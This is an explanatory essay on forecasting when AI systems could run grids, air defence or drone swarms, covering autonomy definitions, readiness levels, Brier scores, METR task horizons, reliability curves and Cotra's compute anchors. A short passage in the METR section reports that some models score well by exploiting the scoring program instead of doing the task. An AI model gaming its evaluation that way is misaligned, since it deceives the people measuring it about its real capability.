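# Forecasting when AI systems could coordinate infrastructure or weapons, and how well such forecasts have done

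## What is being forecast, and what counts as feasible

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine or method will exist, work dependably or come into general use. Businesses mostly look one to five years ahead, while armed forces often look much further because their equipment takes so long to build. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, a major US defence programme commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first operation, and the underlying research often takes another ten years or more.

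Some of these forecasts concern artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could run a power grid, an air traffic network, an air defence or a large force of unmanned weapons, with or without human supervision. Forecasters disagree widely about when such systems will be feasible, partly because they use the same terms to mean different things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found this problem in forecasts of AI that could do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Forecasters often used one name for different events, though even those who shared a definition still disagreed about when it would be met.

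The same thing happens with much simpler events. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robotic forces. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, in the Straits Times, reported that the command had been created. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, in the National Law Review, describes it as still a concept, with a pathway to it due by October 2027. A forecast of such a command "by 2026" would therefore be right according to the first article and wrong according to the second.

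### Two systems that coordinate

A coordinating system allocates tasks and resources among many machines or sites in real time. In a regional power grid, for example, a control room decides how much each power station should produce. A grid stores little electricity compared with what it carries, so supply has to match demand from one second to the next. Suppose the region needs 1,000 megawatts. A wind farm offers 700 at almost no cost, but its line can carry only 500, so the dispatcher takes 500 and buys the rest from more expensive gas plants closer to the city. With hundreds of plants and lines, the calculation is longer but works the same way, and software already does much of the routine part. The job is harder when a storm takes out three lines at once, or when operators have to restart a dead network piece by piece. A forecast that "AI will run the grid" tells readers little unless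 the forecaster specifies whether it includes such emergencies.

Interceptors are the scarce resource in air defence. Suppose two missiles are approaching, one headed for a city and one for a runway, and the crew have three interceptors, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of a hit. They value the city at five runways. If they send two interceptors at the missile headed for the city and one at the other, the expected loss is 5 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.3, or 0.75 runways. Using all three to protect the city raises the expected loss to about 1.14, because nothing stops the missile headed for the runway. A crew can work this out for two missiles, but not for fifty missiles, six launch sites and a possible second wave in under a minute.

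Military writers use the term "battle management" for assigning sensors and weapons to targets during a fight. It is one part of command and control, the wider work of interpreting information, making decisions, and passing orders to forces. A swarm of drones is a coordinating system if its members divide the targets among themselves, but a single homing missile is not, however advanced its seeker.

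Kott and Perconti point to a further ambiguity in how much of the technology a forecast covers. In missile defense, a forecast may refer to a component, such as the program that pairs interceptors with missiles, to the complete system of radars, launchers, radio links and consoles, or to the capability the user wants, such as enabling a city to survive a mass attack. The component can be ready many years before the capability is achieved.

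### How much authority the machine has

A coordinating system can advise people, act after a person approves, or act alone. Asking what happens if the operator does nothing helps to tell these apart.

| Authority | Regional grid | Air defence | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Software proposes output levels; the dispatcher gives the orders | Software ranks the threats; the crew choose and fire | Nothing happens |
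| Acts after approval | Software prepares the orders and sends them once the dispatcher accepts | Software pairs interceptors with missiles and fires once the crew consent | Nothing happens |
| Acts alone | Software sends the orders; a dispatcher, if present, can override them | Software fires; a crew, if present, can stop it | The orders go out and the interceptors launch |

The Pentagon's categories are slightly different. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which can engage targets without approval but let an operator stop an engagement that is going wrong. Just Security's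 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to the academic ones, with a human "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon and "on the loop" of a supervised one. In the table's terms, a system that needs approval has a human in the loop. A system that acts alone may have a human on the loop or none at all, so forecasters should specify which they mean.

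A machine may also be able to do more than its owners allow. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to make the final decision on each target. The Altius could therefore be described, with evidence, either as acting alone or as acting after approval.

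Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised systems that protect occupied bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or saturating attacks, as long as the targets are equipment rather than people. The US military can therefore grant a machine the authority to fire most easily in air defence, and a forecast date that is right for air defence may be far too early for an attacking swarm.

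These definitions were written for weapons, but a coordinating system may operate at a level above them. According to Just Security, it is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories would cover AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step operations, or a network in which the autonomy lies in the links between platforms. In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive within 90 days, so it would help for forecasts that use the Pentagon's terms to specify the 2023 edition.

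### Demonstrated, qualified, in service

"Feasible" can mean that someone has shown a system to work once (demonstrated), that the complete system has passed full testing (qualified), or that people use it routinely (in service). Engineers grade this progress in technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, for basic principles, to 9. A prototype that works in realistic surroundings is at about level 6 or 7, the actual system is at level 8 once it has passed its tests and demonstrations, and it reaches level 9 when it has worked successfully in real missions.

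A hypothetical case shows how far apart the dates for different meanings of "feasible" can be. In 2029 a utility lets an AI system run one region's grid for a single night, with engineers standing by, and there are no outages. In 2037 the regulator certifies the finished product after two years of trials, which include simulated storms and cyberattacks. In 2046 most large control rooms in the country use it every day. Three people who wrote in 2026 that AI would be able to run the grid "by 2029", "by 2037" and "by 2046" could all have been right, each about a different milestone, even though their forecasts seemed to span seventeen years.

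Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability existing, being deployed, and affecting society at large. For example, one forecaster might expect human-level AI by 2030 and another no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right. They cite research on the electrification of US factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after first adoption. They also warn against assuming such gaps for AI, since software can spread almost at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Power grids seem closer to the factory case, because the software has to be connected to old equipment and someone has to be accountable for blackouts.

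The best sense of "feasible" to use depends on the system. When Kott and Perconti scored old military forecasts, they deliberately required level 8 rather than level 9. They argue that a weapon can be used in real missions only if there is a war, which depends on politics. That seems right for air defence, though a test range can only imitate an enemy who adapts. The argument is much weaker for a grid, which operates every day, so if nobody uses a certified system after ten years, that should raise doubts about the certificate. Their rule was also looser than "level 8" suggests. They counted a technology as available if it was for sale or in operational use, even as an experiment, and a product can be on sale without having passed any test.

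"Fielded", the usual military word, is also ambiguous. The Department of Defense defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use, or making it available for such use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments. A system stored in a depot, ready for use, can therefore count as fielded even if it is not in service in the sense of routine use.

### Dates and probabilities

A forecast's lead time is the number of years between the date it is made and the date it is about. Muehlhauser (2019) calls a forecast long-range if its lead time is ten years or more (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*).

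Few events happen in exactly the predicted year, so scoring a forecast requires a hit window, the span of years around the predicted date that still counts as correct. Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti describe, allowed 30 per cent of the lead time on either side. A forecast made in 2026 for 2046 has a lead time of 20 years and a margin of six, so anything from 2040 to 2052 is a hit. A forecast made in the same year for 2031 has a margin of only a year and a half. Under this rule, a system that arrives in 2036 is too early for a forecast of "in 2046", although it would fulfil a forecast of "by 2046". Kott and Perconti instead accepted anything that had arrived by the target year.

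A date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. Muehlhauser observes that if half of someone's predictions come true, that is a poor record for a person who claimed 90 per cent confidence but a fitting one for a person who claimed 50 per cent. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Checking it requires many forecasts, because a single event given a 20 per cent chance can happen without showing whether the forecaster was well calibrated. It also requires numerical probabilities, because people use words like "possibly" and "likely" for very different degrees of confidence.

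The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance and five of them happen. The five events that happened score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the five that did not score (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, for an average of 0.41. A forecaster who said 50 per cent every time would have averaged 0.25. If nine of the ten events had happened, the first forecaster would have averaged 0.09.

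Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, their expected penalty is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Forecasters can score well by answering easy questions. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about a fair coin, or score very well by giving a 1 per cent chance every year to things that obviously won't happen. Muehlhauser proposes comparing forecasters with a simple baseline on the same questions, such as assuming the past trend continues.

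### Writing a forecast that someone can check

Forecasts can be scored only if people can agree on whether the event happened. Muehlhauser found past long-range forecasting exercises hard to learn from, partly because so many of their forecasts were vague. His examples include a precise 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000, and a vague 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from many menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

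Muehlhauser puts the 1967 forecast among those precise enough to judge. It gives a quantity, a place and a year, but leaves some details unclear. The figure of 3,700 megawatts is far too small for all the power stations in the six member countries, so the forecaster almost certainly meant only nuclear plants, and by 2000 the six members had become fifteen. One more sentence could have specified which plants and countries the forecast covered. The 1964 forecast is too vague to fix that way. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast came true early on one reading and had plainly failed by 2000 on another.

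Current plans for AI in weapons use similar phrases. National Law Review reports that on 1 October 2026 the acting secretary of the US Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. "Fires" is the military term for attacks by artillery, rockets and missiles. This wording may be good enough for a plan, but as a forecast it leaves open whether one battery would count, whether a soldier approves each target, how well the system has to work, and whether the deadline is the start or the end of that fiscal year.

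A checkable version could give a 10 per cent probability that two conditions will be met by 30 September 2028. First, at least one US Army battery must have in operational use a system that assigns targets among six or more launchers and fires without a person approving each target, though an operator can stop it. Second, a published report by the Pentagon's test office must show that at least 95 of 100 assignments in the system's operational test went to targets the commander meant to attack. The numbers here are only illustrative.

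The clause about the published report is there because even a precise forecast can be impossible to check in practice. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people 15 and over. Figures on weapons may also be secret, and Kott and Perconti had to leave out technologies too sensitive to judge from open sources.

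A hundred trials can more or less support a claim that a system is 95 per cent reliable, but not 99.9 per cent, the kind of figure people may want before they hand over a grid or a missile battery. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand tries takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

With a lead time of two years, this is a short-range forecast. Changing the date to 2046 would make it a long-range one and should raise the probability. Allowing a soldier to approve each target, or requiring only one successful demonstration, should also raise it. Someone who gives 60 per cent to a demonstration with human approval and 10 per cent to routine service without it is being consistent, because adding a condition cannot raise the probability.

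## Extrapolating the length and reliability of tasks AI can do

Forecasters often justify a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance of an autonomous missile battery by 2028, by trend extrapolation, which means assuming that a measured trend will continue at its past rate. The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR tracks the task horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues treat task horizons as one of several imperfect signals that forecasters should read together.

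METR's tasks are nearly all software work, and its headline figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A forecast about power grids or air defence has to account for the different kind of work and the need for higher reliability.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of more than a hundred self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to finish as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who completed it. If a task has no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from its own quality checks.

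AI models then attempt the same tasks, with six independent runs per task and automatic scoring. In some runs, the model gets a good score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for these runs with keyword searches and language models, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score, so the results depend partly on their judgement.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR uses a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

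*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*50)^β)

where *T*50 is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and *T*50 is two hours. The model then completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. It completes 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours. AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) usually finish their successful tasks several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another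 third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people whom METR times also know little about the project beforehand, like new hires or freelancers. A grid dispatcher with twenty years in the same control room would probably finish a comparable task much faster. The same AI would have a shorter time horizon if it were measured against the dispatcher's times.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope of the fitted line gives the number of doublings per month.

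A few values from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) show how to calculate the doubling time for task length. GPT-4 (March 2023) could do tasks of about 4 minutes, o1 (December 2024) about 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours. From GPT-4 to o1, task length grew tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months.

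Much of the disagreement about the doubling time comes from the start date people choose for the trend. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time in 2024 alone may have been four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

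| Doubling time | Releases covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | From 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues |
| About 4 months, tentatively | 2024 | METR, July 2025 |
| 196 days (6.4 months) | From 2019 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | From 2023 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |
| 89 days (2.9 months) | From 2024 to late 2025 | METR, January 2026 |

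In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of growth on the fastest trend.

The pace could slow down or speed up from here. The post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that the recent trend is tenfold growth a year, and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But a METR investigation published in November 2026 found that the scores of models from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research.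 If that continues, even the 89-day figure could be too slow.

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal for a forecast two or three years ahead. Three years contain about five doublings at seven months each and twelve at three months each. The choice matters less over ten years, because even the slower trend gives about seventeen doublings, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into about a thousand years of full-time work. The main doubts about a long-range forecast are whether the trend will last that long and whether task length is what limits these systems.

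### The top of the chart

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's estimates for the best models are imprecise because it has too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models had begun to complete some of the hardest ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The first version of the suite also had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six samples in the range of two to four hours when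 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most came from cybersecurity contests, so a company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by training it on such contests.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

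A deeper objection is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. On Lee's figures, leading models covered most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, when time horizons were growing more slowly than they did later. The later speed-up is therefore hard to explain as an effect of easy tasks.

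METR updated its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that the new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

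### From half the time to 99 per cent

A dispatcher could not use a system that made the right decision only half the time, so a forecast about control needs the horizon at a much higher success rate. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same small chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50 per cent horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

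If the failure rate per minute is λ, the chance of success on a task of *t* minutes is e^(−λ*t*). It falls to *q* when *t* equals ln(1/*q*)/λ, and to one half when *t* equals ln 2/λ. Dividing the first by the second removes λ and leaves

*T*q = *T*50 × ln(1/*q*) / ln 2

For a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, this gives an 80 per cent horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes.

The measured horizons at 80 per cent are shorter than that. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart at 4 hours. The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80 per cent horizons about five times shorter than 50 per cent ones. At that ratio, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours implies an 80 per cent horizon of 3.2 hours. Ord's formula makes 80 per cent horizons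 only about three times shorter. Models evidently fail more of the short tasks than a constant rate would predict, so the 14 minutes is probably too long.

Ord came to the same view in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter, *k*. The value of *k* is 1 when the failure rate is constant and less than 1 when the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, with little change as models improved, and about 0.37 for people. The horizon for a success rate *q* then becomes *T*50 × (ln(1/*q*)/ln 2)^(1/*k*).

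The table applies three curves to the same 50 per cent horizon. The last column uses a β of 1, which reproduces Naam's figure of 4 hours.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

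The logistic and Weibull curves roughly agree at 80 per cent reliability but differ widely at 99 per cent, where there is very little data. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99 per cent horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He calls horizons at 99 per cent "deeply uncertain".

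The declining failure rate also has more than one possible explanation. Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Or some tasks may be beyond a model whatever their length, as GPT-5's results suggest. The model would fail those tasks early, leaving the easier ones, so the overall failure rate would decline over time. The second explanation would be better for operators, who might learn which tasks not to give the model.

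METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have risen in parallel. If that is right, today's 99 per cent horizon will take about six doublings to reach 16 hours under a constant failure rate, and about ten under the Weibull model. The choice between these two assumptions therefore changes the forecast by roughly four doublings, which over a few years matters about as much as the choice of doubling time.

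Whether 99 per cent reliability is enough depends on how often the system acts and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A system that adjusts a power grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day, would make almost three bad decisions a day at 99 per cent and about one every five weeks at 99.99 per cent. Most bad adjustments would cost a little money until the next adjustment corrected them. An air defence system may make far fewer decisions, but it can't call back an interceptor that is about to hit an airliner.

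A day of routine dispatch is also not a 24-hour task in METR's sense. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Routine dispatch looks similar, so it requires extreme reliability over short tasks. Restarting a grid after a total blackout is closer to METR's idea of a long task, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A system that ran the grid without people would need to handle both kinds of work.

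### Dividing the work among agents

A natural response to unreliable agents is to use more of them, but METR's trend provides little evidence about how well that works. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's January 2026 critique, quotes METR's statement that none of its tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents, and that coordinating or competing with them would probably make tasks harder.

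Under the failure models, splitting a task among several agents doesn't by itself make success more likely, though it may save time if the parts can run side by side. If one agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task, the task could instead be split into four 4-hour parts, each given to a fresh agent. Under a constant failure rate, each part succeeds 84 per cent of the time and all four succeed 50 per cent of the time, the same as for the single agent. With *k* at 0.6, each part succeeds only 74 per cent of the time and all four succeed 30 per cent of the time, because every new agent has to get through the failure-prone start again.

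If a check catches every failed part and a second agent gets one try at each, the chance of completing all four parts rises to 90 per cent under the constant rate and 76 per cent under the Weibull, assuming the second agent's failures are independent of the first's. Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, though. GPT-5 failed every run of about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and adding more GPT-5 agents would not fix a part like that.

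The benefit of extra agents therefore depends heavily on how good the check is and how early it comes. Grid engineers can run proposed orders through a simulation before sending them. An air defence crew can simulate an engagement too, but the simulation depends on guesses about what the missiles will do next. The crew can't be certain a plan works until the interceptors hit or miss, and by then there may be no time to try again.

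Splitting the work also means that someone has to divide the targets so that five drones don't attack the same truck, and update the division when radio links fail. The arithmetic above leaves out the effort this takes and the chance that it goes wrong, so it overstates how well the group would do.

### From software tasks to control rooms

METR's work comes closest to physical operations in its 2025 study of other domains, which included self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR reports exponential trends there similar to those in software, but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, so even if AI improves as quickly at grid control as at software, it may be starting from years behind.

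Control room work resembles software work in one way: a dispatcher reads measurements from screens and sends orders as messages, which an AI could do without a robot body. The physical difficulty comes from sensors that give false readings, equipment that responds late or not at all, and irreversible damage. In air traffic control, pilots can also misunderstand instructions.

Records of real software work inside AI companies suggest how much results change outside a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without help. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. The October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as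 long. If the mix of tasks stayed much the same, the length agents could handle at those modest success rates more than doubled in seven months, broadly in line with METR's trend.

Reliability looks much weaker in the same kind of data. Naam estimates that the 80 per cent horizon for real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. From June to October the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly than METR's trend would imply. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster than the people METR times, so a task that METR would count as two hours might take such an expert 12 minutes. Naam puts the full gap between the benchmark projections and the companies' data at a factor of 33 to 41, more than this difference in speed explains.

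Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and 35 per cent of the time at launching one. Monitoring a run is roughly comparable to watching a power grid and raising an alarm, while launching one means taking action. If the same difference appears in control rooms, AI systems will be ready to advise well before they are ready to act alone.

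Tasks that a program can score may improve faster than others, because reinforcement learning depends on a clear signal of success. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when an automatic test did. A program can score much of grid control, since it can measure frequency, cost and the number of homes without power. In air defence, a program can count interceptions, but deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile may require a judgement that even officers would dispute afterwards.

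Two other gaps in METR's tasks matter more for weapons than for software. According to passages Witkin quotes, few of the tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A missile battery has a fixed number of interceptors, and one bad choice in using them may lead to the loss of a city.

The tasks also involve no enemy. The average success rate on a random sample of problems predicts the success rate in use only if the problems met in use come from the same mix. An attacker chooses the problems and will repeat whichever one the system fails. A defensive battery that stops 99 of 100 kinds of attack would score 99 per cent on a test range that picked them at random, but might stop almost nothing once an enemy had found the kind it can't stop.

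## How the dates depend on compute

Extrapolating task horizons assumes that whatever has been lengthening them will keep doing so. Much of the growth has come from compute, the computing power that companies use to develop and run AI models, so some forecasters predict capabilities from projections of compute. They estimate how much training compute a capability needs, project how much will be available each year, and find the first year with enough. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

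Suppose a model that can run a power grid takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, and the largest training run this year uses 10²⁷. If the largest runs grow tenfold a year, someone could train that model two years from now. Forecasters can measure the growth rate fairly well, but the training requirement is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much compute a capability needs until a model has it.

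### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the compute requirement in advance is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written when she was at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), which would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, and weighted six ways of doing this, which she called "anchors". The table combines her weights with medians from her report and from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

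| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A neural network on the scale of the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Similar processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
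| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. *D* is the number of examples the model needs, which rises with its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. She called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty.

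*H* would vary widely across coordinating systems. An AI that sets the output of power stations can see the effect on cost and frequency within minutes, but one that schedules maintenance might not see the effect of neglecting a transformer until it fails years later. All else being equal, lengthening the feedback time from one second to one day multiplies the training compute by 86,400.

A coordinating system may also need far less compute than transformative AI. In 2019, Google DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a video game in which players command many units at once in real time. Cotra estimates that its training took about 10²³ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of her lowest anchor. Enough compute for coordination inside a simulator was therefore available years ago. AlphaStar's result doesn't show how much more compute an AI needs to deal with faulty sensors or a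 storm unlike any in its training.

### From 2050 to 2040, and the criticism

Cotra projected the available compute by assuming that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The model gave about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

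In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had decided that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could then speed up everything else. Her earlier estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 had also been nearly ten times too low.

Critics objected to both the anchors and the growth rates, as Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI that past trends couldn't capture. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model rested on one or two rough guesses, such as the one about algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had spent the least time on.

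Cotra's largest error was in how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the figure was closer to 3. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that training compute adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Getting from there to the medium-horizon anchor would take 21 years at the expected rate, until 2041, and 11 years at the actual rate. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow after 2025 and gave some weight to much larger compute requirements.

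Other forecasters have used the same approach and reached very different dates. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the organisers of a forecasting tournament ran Cotra's model with the 2022 predictions of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions. The median moved to about 2090. Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research and got a median of 2043. John Crox updated Davidson's version with data up to 2025 and got 2030.

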